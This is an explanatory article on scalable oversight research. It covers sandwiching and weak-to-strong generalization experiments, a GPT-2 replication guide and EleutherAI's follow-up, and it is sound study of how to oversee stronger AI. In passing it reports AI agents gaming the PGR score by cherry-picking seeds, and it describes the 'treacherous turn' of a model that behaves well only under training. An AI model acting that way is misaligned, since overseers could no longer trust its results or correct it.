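# Small-model replications of weak-to-strong generalization and sandwiching experiments

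## The two original experiments and what they measure

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on methods that let an overseer judge or train an AI system more capable than the overseer. Two experimental designs simulate this situation. In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable model on a less capable model's answers, including its mistakes, and measure how much the trained model outperforms the less capable one. In a sandwiching experiment, people without expertise in a subject try to get reliable work from a model that knows more about it than they do, and experts then grade the results. Anthropic published the first sandwiching experiment in 2022 and OpenAI the first weak-to-strong experiments in 2023, each using its own large models. Other researchers have since replicated both designs with small open models (models whose weights anyone can download), often on modest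 budgets.

### Why researchers need a stand-in

Developers steer language models largely with human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses, and training reinforces the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good response from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

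To test whether an oversight method works, researchers have to compare the overseer's verdicts with the correct answers (the ground truth). When an AI system outperforms everyone, nobody has those answers. Researchers therefore study a smaller version of the problem, using an overseer weak enough for an existing model to outperform and questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the overseer does not.

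The need has grown more pressing as AI agents take on research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the mistakes left in these agents' work will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It names two leading candidates for training agents on work that people find hard to check: generalization from limited supervision, and better supervision, which is the only one it calls scalable oversight. Each of the two original experiments studies one of these. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the case for them still rests mostly on experiments.

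### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) started with the example of asking GPT-3 what to do when you are sick. GPT-3's training data included a vast amount of text about symptoms and treatments, and certain prompts suggested that it could use this information. But by default it continued a prompt roughly as a random internet user might, so users got less out of it than it was capable of. Cotra asked how people who understood less medicine than the model could close that gap, and how they would know they had closed it.

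The question matters only for what the post calls "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving medical advice, where no simple program can score the result. By contrast, the Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good, but nobody needs to recognize them, because wins and losses provide all the training signal it needs.

Cotra suggested placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable, and then helping the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of the post's examples, expert software engineers first fine-tune a model to write short functions. Then people who cannot code try to match that performance using their own process. In another example, people who speak only English or only French, and perhaps own a dictionary, translate between the two languages. The non-experts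 may train other models to explain technical terms to them, or split the problem into small pieces and share them out.

They may not use the experts. A commenter on the post argued that this rule makes the problem interesting, and that no data from experts should enter the training process at all. Cotra agreed and regretted not having stressed it. Without the rule, the exercise becomes ordinary training on expert examples, which would not help in a future where there are no experts to ask.

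Cotra offered an argument from continuity for expecting success at this scale to carry over to models that outperform every expert. If one set of tools lifts non-experts to expert level in several subjects, from several starting levels of skill, without ever drawing on expert knowledge, there is no particular reason for the tools to stop working as a model goes from slightly below the best human to slightly above. The argument is weakest against a model that behaves well only while people can still check it. Cotra discussed a version of this problem, the "treacherous turn", in which a model acts helpfully during training and causes harm afterwards, and was very uncertain how much the near-term work would bear on it.

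The same commenter had a more mundane doubt. Business owners who know no law and lawyers who don't know what the owners want have faced the sandwiching problem for centuries, the commenter argued, yet owners who also know the law still tend to get better contracts. The commenter gave an 80% probability that sandwiching can't be solved in a way that generalizes across subjects without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that few people had tried yet, so it could be anywhere from "pretty easy" to "very hard".

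### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave the three parties their lasting names: non-expert participants, model and expert evaluators. They then ran a reduced version of Cotra's proposal, in which participants could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Their experiment produced a set of answers from people rather than the better-trained model that Cotra's design produces.

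The team used two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU's questions come largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and many require specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of short stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Any fluent college graduate can answer its questions given enough time, so the team allowed only five minutes. Participants were therefore limited by their own lack of knowledge on MMLU and by an imposed time limit on QuALITY. The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful in conversation.

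Ten people took part, five on each question set. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone. Bowman and colleagues warned them in the instructions that simply letting the assistant answer would get them less than three quarters right. After each question the interface showed the correct answer, which real overseers of a superhuman system would never get. The researchers accepted this compromise so that participants could learn which strategies worked.

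They also discarded one person from each group. The discarded MMLU participant scored 84% alone, against an average of 57% for the other four; on QuALITY the figures were 89% and 49%. Both discarded participants outscored the model, so neither was the non-expert that the design requires. The exclusion is defensible, but it also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. The table gives the remaining participants' accuracy in per cent.

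| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, confidence-weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

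The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and kept the version that a separate scoring model rated highest. A single person with the assistant still beat it by about ten points on both question sets. With 100 questions in each condition, chance in which questions were drawn can move a score by around four points either way, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain. Voting also improves accuracy without the assistant. Four unaided people voting together on MMLU scored 66%, the same as the model's best score, so 66% is the fair comparison for the assisted vote of 78%.

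The participants' gains took effort. On MMLU, they averaged about eleven conversation turns and two restarts per question. They restarted because the assistant tended to stick to a mistake once it had made one. Some asked it separately whether each answer option was true or false and looked for inconsistencies. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real.

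The participants' confidence is more troubling. Access to the assistant raised it from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The assisted group's pooled confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but the group got only 81% of those right. An overseer who is almost certain but wrong about one time in five is a weak safeguard, and Bowman and colleagues themselves ruled out high-stakes use of the protocol. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the gains probably came partly from facts the participants knew and the model did not.

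### The first weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI removed people from the experiment and used a small model as the overseer. This makes the experiment fast and repeatable, and lets anyone run it with any pair of models on any task that has an answer key.

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict text. It has not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Each example has a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give. A hard label is a yes or no, while a soft label is a probability, such as 0.8 for yes, that also records how sure the labeler was.

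Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. For yes-or-no questions, it depends on a cut-off, usually 0.5. A model that scores every true statement 0.4 and every false one 0.3 separates the two perfectly, but with that cut-off it labels every statement false and gets only half of a balanced test right. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly drawn positive example above a randomly drawn negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The OpenAI team reported accuracy, while some later experiments use ROC AUC.

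The experiment consists of three training runs.

1. Fine-tune a small base model on ground truth, using half of the training data. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the other half, errors included, are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large base model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This is the strong ceiling, a reference point for what the large model can do on the task.

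All three then take the same test, which the experimenter grades against ground truth. The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

PGR = (student score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the strong ceiling 80% and the strong student 72%. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. Because PGR divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, a small gap makes it sensitive to noise. If the gap is only two points, one point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5. PGR also doesn't measure absolute quality, since a student can recover the whole gap to a mediocre ceiling.

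Training pushes the student to reproduce the weak labels, and a student that did so perfectly would make all of its supervisor's mistakes, leaving PGR at zero. Burns and colleagues hypothesized that the student could outperform its supervisor because a large pretrained model may already represent, for example, the difference between a true and a false answer to a science question. The weak labels would then only need to identify the task.

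"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. It used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. With naive fine-tuning, meaning training on the weak labels with the ordinary loss and no added method, students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

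The best results came from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the team converted into yes-or-no questions. Students had a PGR above 0.2 even with the weakest supervisors, and the largest students often passed 0.5. PGR rose with the size of the student, which is encouraging if the worry is about ever larger models. The paper is not quite consistent about its headline number. According to the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, but in the detailed results the median is about 0.25 for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

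The results were different for chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor and student were close in size, but for any given supervisor it fell as the student got larger. Some large students with very weak supervisors did worse after fine-tuning on the weak labels than before it.

Results were worst for reward modeling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. On the data that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth. Burns and colleagues concluded from this that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

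They then looked for improvements and found a different one for each task. For the language datasets it was an added term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. The paper calls it an auxiliary confidence loss; it is the log-confidence loss of the later replications. In outline:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, the same prediction rounded to yes or no)

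CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The first term trains the student to match its supervisor's labels. The second trains it towards its own predictions, rounded to yes or no, even when they contradict the weak label. The second term's weight, α, rises during the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so that the student follows its supervisor at first and relies more on its own predictions later. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new term raised median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. The method also uses some outside information, because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as yes, which suits datasets that the team had balanced in advance.

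No method worked in every setting. Bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a medium one and the medium one then labels data for a large one, helped in chess but brought only small gains on the language datasets and none in reward modeling. In reward modeling, first fine-tuning the student on the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points of PGR.

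In another test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt stating the weak supervisor's verdict, which made copying the supervisor trivial. Average PGR under naive fine-tuning dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. Much of the effect therefore seems to depend on the supervisor's errors being hard for the student to predict. This is a concern because they expect future models to be good at predicting human errors, one of several differences they admit between their setup and the real problem.

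The appendix contains a version of the experiment that needs little compute, using image classifiers instead of GPT-4. AlexNet, a vision model from 2012, was the supervisor. It labeled pictures for the student, a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. The supervisor was right on 56.6% of test images, the student on 64.2% and the ceiling on 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. OpenAI's announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), came with open-source code and a $10 million grants program for outside researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used the same design, measuring PGR for a pair of small Qwen models.

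### What each design holds fixed

In the OpenAI design, the weak supervisor labels its examples once, without help, and never receives the student's outputs. The experimenter varies only the student's side, such as the student's size or the loss. PGR therefore measures how well a model generalizes from flawed labels. The supervisor itself does not improve, so even with a PGR of 0.9 it would be no better at identifying which of the student's answers are correct.

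The Anthropic design uses one assistant with fixed weights and mainly compares the accuracy of people who can talk to it with that of people who cannot. This comparison measures whether assistance improves the overseer's judgments. It does not show what a model would learn from those judgments, because the experiment did not train a model on them.

Assisted people give better answers than they would alone, but some are still wrong, so their answers are the kind of imperfect labels that a strong student is trained on. Bowman and colleagues suggest that developers could use such answers to update the model, and Burns and colleagues describe their own approach as complementary to methods that improve the supervision. In Cotra's full proposal, non-experts must first reach good judgments and then train a model with them, but neither original experiment included both steps.

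## Running a weak-to-strong experiment on open models, step by step

Replicating the experiment requires two open models, a dataset with an answer key and, at the smallest scale, one rented graphics card. The three training runs are the same as in the original experiment, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes them as the usual pipeline in later work. Smaller choices vary between studies, and at least one, when to stop training, can change PGR by 0.1 or more.

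### Choosing the models and dividing the data

A usable pair of models has a weak supervisor that beats guessing and a strong model that clearly beats the supervisor. It also helps if both train quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters for these reasons, and each fine-tuning run took under two hours.

Supervisors need so little compute that an experiment can include many of them. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used 28, from about 60 million to 774 million parameters, to label data for a single student, Qwen-7B. *EnsemW2S* (2025) took both models from Pythia, a series with many sizes, so that supervisor and student differed mainly in size.

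Most replications use yes-or-no questions, which are easy to score. As in the original, the supervisor trains on the first half of the data and labels the second half. If it labeled the items it trained on, it could repeat memorized answers, and its labels would overstate its ability.

A four-option question can yield yes-or-no items, one for each option. Burns and colleagues kept all items that share a question or premise in the same half of the data. Otherwise, a supervisor that had learned the right answer to a question could reject the other options without knowing any science.

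The test set stays separate from both halves and keeps its correct labels. Researchers who want to stop training early also need a separate validation set to decide when to stop.

### Training the supervisor and collecting its labels

A language model's last layer scores every possible next piece of text. For yes-or-no questions, researchers replace it with a classification head, a small layer with two outputs, and fine-tune the model on the first half of the data. On their language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained for two epochs (full passes through the data), with 32 examples per step.

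The supervisor then labels the second half, and the experimenter chooses between soft and hard labels. The choice changes how strongly a wrong label affects the student. With cross-entropy, each item moves the student's raw score in proportion to the label minus the student's prediction. Suppose the supervisor gives a false statement a 0.55 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.10. The difference is 0.45 with the soft label and 0.90 with the hard label, which is rounded up to 1, so the hard label moves the student in the wrong direction twice as strongly.

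Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language datasets and found that they were typically well calibrated, meaning that a label of 0.55 is wrong about 45% of the time. Training on soft labels therefore gives less weight to the labels most likely to be wrong. For chess, where the output is a move, the team used the supervisor's most likely move as a hard label. Hard labels are closer to what a human reviewer usually provides, which is a verdict without a probability.

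Another option is to train the student only on labels the supervisor is confident about. Burns and colleagues kept the most confident 5% to 20% of examples in each class. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Training the student and the ceiling

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the student. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the weights and trains a small correction to each layer, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two extra numbers for each weight it trains, so LoRA saves a lot of memory. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, used rank 8 with an 8-billion-parameter student.

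Burns and colleagues also tested LoRA at several ranks to see whether limiting how much the student can change could keep it from fitting its supervisor's mistakes. They found no improvement, so the reason to use LoRA is that training takes fewer computing resources.

The harder decision is when to stop training, because a student trained on weak labels can get worse at the real task while it gets better at matching its supervisor. When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy against the correct labels rise and then fall well before the student had finished one pass through the data.

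Burns and colleagues call it "cheating" to test the student against the correct labels during training and keep the version that scores best, and they do it only to estimate how much overfitting hurts performance. On the language datasets, this raised PGR by about 0.15 over training to the end and by about 0.10 over stopping based on the weak labels. Some of that gain is luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The rest comes from using the correct labels to choose a version, which a real overseer could not do.

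There are two other legitimate ways to decide when to stop training. The experimenter can fix the number of epochs in advance, as Burns and colleagues did for chess (five) and reward modeling (one). Or they can stop when the student best matches the supervisor's labels on the validation set, as Burns and colleagues did for the language datasets and EleutherAI did later. By the figures above, stopping on weak labels raises PGR by about 0.05 compared with training to the end.

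An experimenter who picks the learning rate, loss or random seed by its test score is also using the correct labels. Burns and colleagues say they checked results against ground truth many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process. Wen and colleagues let AI agents request PGR scores without limit, and report that the agents gamed the score by cherry-picking random seeds, among other things.

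Ideally, the strong ceiling and the student train on the same items with the same settings, so that only the labels differ. A badly trained ceiling makes the student look better because it shrinks the gap the student has to recover.

### OpenAI's public code

Burns and colleagues released code that runs all of these steps on open models. By default, it trains GPT-2 on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions. The default run trains every weight for two epochs on soft labels, with the ordinary loss and a single random seed. The code also has settings for the three larger GPT-2 models and for Qwen models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

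The main script takes a list of models, trains each on correct labels and then trains students for every pairing, including each model on its own labels. Two models require five training runs, and the seven models in the plotting notebook require 35. An older script would need 84 runs for those seven because it trained a supervisor, a student and a ceiling separately for each pairing. The main script reuses the same run as supervisor in one pairing and ceiling in another, so the ceiling learns from the first half of the data and the student from the second. The older script trained both on the second half, which makes the comparison cleaner.

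The code is a reduced version of the original experiment. The GPT-4 family and ChatGPT's preference data remain private, and the chess task is missing. The code includes only SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA from the original 22 language datasets. It adds Amazon product reviews and a set of human preferences published by Anthropic. For the preference data, it shows the model one response at a time instead of a pair to compare, so a result on this dataset does not replicate the paper's reward-modeling result.

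The code uses no validation set or early stopping, so a large student may train past its best point. Its log-confidence loss also differs from the paper's. In the paper, the weight on the student's own predictions rises steadily, but in the code it rises to 0.05 over the first tenth of training and then jumps to 0.5, regardless of the student's size. An experiment that uses the code's version of this loss therefore tests a slightly different method from the paper's.

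Burns and colleagues have stated in the instructions since an early version that the code is "not well tested" and that its settings differ from the paper's. They report qualitatively similar results "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds".

Hardware needs rise quickly with model size. A beginner's published run of the two smallest GPT-2 models used one rented RTX A6000 card with 48 GB of memory. The code was written for library versions from late 2023, and newer versions required a one-line change to how it saves models. According to comments in Burns and colleagues' code, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B probably need many graphics cards, and Qwen-72B uses about 60 GB on each of eight cards, even with a training algorithm that uses less memory than Adam. These figures are for full fine-tuning, and LoRA needs considerably less memory.

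### A worked run with GPT-2

The beginner's run used the default settings and produced five scores on SciQ.

| Model | Source of training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (weak supervisor) | Answer key | 0.650 |
| GPT-2-medium (strong ceiling) | Answer key | 0.699 |
| GPT-2-medium (strong student) | GPT-2 | 0.655 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 | 0.652 |
| GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-medium | 0.689 |

The student beat its supervisor by 0.005, and the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was 0.049. PGR is therefore 0.005 / 0.049, or about 0.10. Recovering a tenth of the gap looks like a small success.

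The script is set to use 10,000 test items, but Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "sciq"* lists only 1,000 in the test split, so the code uses all of them. On a test set that size, the student's lead is five questions. GPT-2 trained on its own labels, with no stronger model involved, gained two questions.

A test score estimates how the model would do on all questions of this kind, and its standard error is the typical size of the error from sampling a limited number of them. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of 164 questions right, which has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 0.65, the standard error is 0.015, or 15 questions. If the two scores had come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference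 would be about 0.021, four times the lead.

Both models answered the same questions, which allows a sharper test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, so that only questions one model got right and the other got wrong count. The published scores do not include individual answers, but the strongest case for the student would be that it kept all 650 of its supervisor's correct answers and added five. If the two models were equally good, each of those five questions would be as likely to favor one model as the other, and all five would favor the same model one time in 16, or about 6%. Even this case misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and any other pattern of answers would be weaker evidence.

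PGR is less certain still, because it divides one noisy difference by another. Write s, w and c for the standard errors of the student's, supervisor's and ceiling's scores. If these errors are independent, then approximately

standard error of PGR = √(s² + (1 − PGR)² w² + PGR² c²) / gap

With all three standard errors at 0.015 and a gap of 0.049, the formula gives a standard error of 0.41. The estimate of 0.10 is therefore compatible with a student that recovered half the gap and with one that did worse than its supervisor. The formula overstates the error somewhat, because the three models share a test set and some of their sampling error cancels out. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 with this pair of models would take roughly 17,000 test questions, more than the 13,679 in all of SciQ.

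Widening the gap between supervisor and ceiling is the easier remedy. If the ceiling were 20 points above the supervisor, the same 1,000 questions would give a standard error of about 0.1. The vision experiment in Burns and colleagues' code has a wide gap and a large test set, and it takes little compute because the student trains only a final layer on top of a frozen model. On 10,000 test images, the AlexNet supervisor scores 56.6%, the better of two students scores 66.6%, and that student's ceiling is 74.0%. This gives a PGR of about 0.57, with a standard error near 0.03. Burns and colleagues reported 0.42 for a student with a similar ceiling. Sampling error can hardly explain a difference that large, so some of it probably comes from the training setup.

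### Recognizing a failed run

When the gap is small, PGR can fall below 0 or rise above 1. The plotting notebook in Burns and colleagues' code leaves out pairings where the supervisor outscored the ceiling, then reports the median PGR of the rest. This is reasonable because PGR has no sensible meaning for those pairings, but when two models are about equally good, the remaining pairings are those where chance favored the larger model. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024), which applied the design to mathematical reasoning, reported PGR for several weak models and concluded that the variation offered no meaningful insight. Publishing the three raw scores next to PGR lets readers see how large the gap was.

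On a saturated dataset, all three models score close to the maximum, so there is almost no performance gap to recover. EleutherAI excluded four datasets on which every model had an ROC AUC above 0.999.

A supervisor near chance is easier to miss, because the gap is wide and PGR can look stable. On balanced yes-or-no data, such a supervisor scores close to 50%. Its labels contain little information about the task, so a PGR near zero reflects the supervisor's failure to learn rather than the student's failure to generalize. *EnsemW2S* found consistent gains from combining several weak models, except where the models were too small to learn anything meaningful. Unbalanced data can hide the problem. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets for the paper, but the public code doesn't balance BoolQ, so a model that always gives the more common answer scores above 50% there without having learned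 anything.

A single random seed doesn't show how much the results vary between seeds. In OpenAI's code, the seed determines which items go into which half, their order, and whether each SciQ question appears with its correct answer or a wrong one. Repeating all the training runs with several seeds shows how much these choices matter, and for GPT-2 this takes little extra compute. But the test questions stay the same across seeds. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for statistics of this kind, notes that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated answers to the same item. Five seeds on SciQ's 1,000 test questions therefore provide much less information than 5,000 separate questions.

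## EleutherAI's replication across 21 language datasets

In 2024, Adam Scherlis, Alex Mallen, Lucia Quirke and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI published *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which replicated the OpenAI experiment with two small open models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B, and the student outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The team then tried several ways to widen the student's lead, but none worked consistently.

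### Datasets and settings

The team began with the 22 language datasets from the original experiment. It ran SciQ twice, with and without each question's supporting passage, and added two more datasets, for a total of 25. Four were uninformative because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly: OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and three of the ETHICS datasets, which test moral judgments. Such scores are surprising for a model with half a billion parameters, and something in the formatting may have revealed the answers.

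EleutherAI divided each dataset into four parts: one with correct labels to train the supervisor, two with weak labels to train and validate the student, and a test set with correct labels. The team trained all models for up to three epochs with rank-8 LoRA and 32 examples per update. It stopped training the student early based on the student's ROC AUC against the weak validation labels.

EleutherAI may have used learning rates tuned on some correct labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, used the same two models and learning rates, and report tuning the rates on correct labels from two datasets. One of these, BoolQ, is also among the 21. If EleutherAI's rates came from the same tuning, the effect on the results was probably small.

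The default training run included the log-confidence loss, with α set to 0.5, so the positive PGR on 21 datasets is not a result for naive fine-tuning. The team also trained students with plain cross-entropy, and the results were similar enough that naive fine-tuning probably beats the supervisor on most of these datasets too. Checking this with the public code requires selecting plain cross-entropy explicitly.

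The PGR values also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because EleutherAI computed them from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. If a student differs from its supervisor only in having scores better centered on the 0.5 cut-off, its PGR is positive when computed from accuracy but zero when computed from ROC AUC.

### Changing the loss

EleutherAI compared weak-to-strong generalization to Bayesian reasoning, in which a conclusion depends on both the evidence and the prior, or what seemed likely beforehand. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the correct answers, since those rules produced them. But pretraining may have given the student a strong prior in favor of the correct answers. If so, the student could do better by relying more on its prior and less on the labels. Most of the methods the team added were meant to make the student do this.

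The log-confidence loss does so by changing the target that the student trains towards. The two-term formula given earlier for this loss is equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a blended target:

loss = CE(student's prediction, (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1)

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.8. The student's prediction rounds to 1, so with α at 0.5 the target is 0.65. The student's prediction is 0.15 above this target and 0.5 above the weak label, so training lowers it much less than training on the weak label alone would. If the supervisor had given it 0.7, the target would be 0.85, and training would make the student more confident.

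The EleutherAI code processed one example at a time, so the team set the threshold at the median of the last 32 predictions instead of the median of a batch. As in the original, about half of the student's predictions round up.

The second variant, the entropy loss, leaves the student's prediction unrounded. The added term then becomes a penalty on entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1:

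loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × entropy of the student's prediction

Both added terms reward confidence, but they differ greatly in how strongly they push predictions near 0.5. At a prediction of 0.55, before multiplying by α, the log-confidence term pushes the student's raw score up with a strength of 0.45 if the prediction rounds up, while the entropy term pushes it up with a strength of only about 0.05. Burns and colleagues had also tried an entropy term and found that it generally did worse than the log-confidence loss in fine-tuning.

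The third variant, the confidence window, uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips examples on which the student's confidence exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. A contradictory label on one of these examples therefore can't directly change the student's prediction.

None of the three was convincingly better than plain cross-entropy, though the log-confidence loss came closest.

### The log-confidence result in detail

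The log-confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were an independent coin flip between the two losses, log-confidence would win 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. By this count, the result looks like fairly good evidence that the added term helps.

A count of wins doesn't measure how large they were, but EleutherAI used two tests that account for size. A paired t-test of the average difference across datasets gave p = .135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and is less sensitive to extreme values, gave p = .079. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the loss had no effect. Neither was below the usual threshold of .05, even though both tests were one-sided, meaning they tested only for an improvement.

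The tests are less favorable than the count because the five losses tended to be larger than the 16 wins. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 21 for the largest. The p-value of .079 implies an average rank of about 15 for the losses and about 10 for the wins. The added term seems to have helped a little on most datasets and done more harm on a few.

These tests give weak evidence of a benefit on a typical language dataset, but with only 21 datasets they could easily miss a small average gain. The datasets also aren't fully independent, because SciQ appears twice. ROC AUC may hide part of the benefit too. Burns and colleagues found that balancing the rounded predictions made a significant difference in a few settings. If some of that gain came from more predictions falling on the correct side of 0.5, it would show up in accuracy but not in ROC AUC.

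The result is roughly consistent with OpenAI's experiment, in which a version of the loss helped the largest students but not the smaller ones. EleutherAI placed its own model pair on OpenAI's scale by assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that estimate, Llama 3 8B used less than 1/50,000 of GPT-4's compute, and the loss has little effect at that scale. But compute grows with the square of model size only if developers increase training text in proportion to model size, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than that. The student therefore probably belongs higher on the scale, which makes the agreement with OpenAI's result less certain than it looks.

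### Relabeling by the student

If a student outperforms its supervisor, its predictions should be better training labels than the supervisor's. EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its training set, then trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B on the new labels. The team did this twice in a row and called it strong-to-strong training.

The method should limit the damage from overfitting, because a second copy that imitated its labels perfectly would reproduce the first student and do no worse. But neither round consistently improved on the original student.

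Relabeling also has a risk that an overseer could not easily detect. It makes sense only if the student is better than its supervisor on the training set, and checking that requires correct labels. The team noted that after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever pattern is most natural for it, even if that pattern is unrelated to the task.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model's weights stay frozen, so a probe can only use information that the model already represents. EleutherAI trained two kinds of probe on the weak labels, using activations from layer 16 of the 32 layers in the pretrained Llama 3 8B. The first was logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. The second was a nearest-neighbor probe, which labels each example according to the 50 training examples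 with the most similar activations.

The team used these probes in three ways:

- **Prediction:** the probe answers the test questions itself, and no one fine-tunes a student.
- **Filtering:** the experimenter drops the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagrees most with the weak label, then trains the student on the rest.
- **Relabeling:** the probe labels the training set, and the student learns from those labels instead of the supervisor's.

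The team also tried TopoFilter, an existing method for cleaning noisy data. It groups examples that share a label and have similar activations, and discards those outside the main group. On seven datasets, its first step alone removed more than 10% of the data.

All three uses performed poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Probes occasionally beat the student on a dataset, but they did badly on many others, and some PGRs were so low that the team cut them off its graph. Logistic regression had a best setting "when it works at all", but changing the layer, the number of neighbors or the strength of regularization produced no clear improvement.

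One likely reason is that the pretrained model doesn't represent these tasks in a form that a simple probe can read. When Burns and colleagues trained final-layer probes on correct labels for some of their language datasets, the probes averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 78% when they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the probe on correct ones, apparently because the fine-tuning made the right answers easier to read from the activations. The EleutherAI probes used the model without any such fine-tuning, so they didn't have this benefit.

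Filtering also had limited room to help. If a quarter of the weak labels are wrong and the filter removes a tenth of the data, even a perfect filter leaves about 17% of the remaining labels wrong. A mediocre one mostly removes useful examples. The failure of these filters doesn't rule out filtering in general. *Trust Functions* (2026) scores how likely each weak label is to be correct and reports nearly lossless weak-to-strong generalization.

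### Has ordinary training already elicited what the student knows?

EleutherAI suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already elicit nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks. This would explain why so many different additions failed, since there would have been little left to elicit.

One way to check the suggestion is to compare the student with the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues describe as roughly everything the strong model knows about a task. If the suggestion is right, PGR should be close to 1. EleutherAI reports a PGR above zero, with results that vary strongly between datasets. This counts against the suggestion but doesn't refute it, because the ceiling model trains on many correct labels and may learn new things from them. Part of the gap would then be knowledge the student didn't already have.

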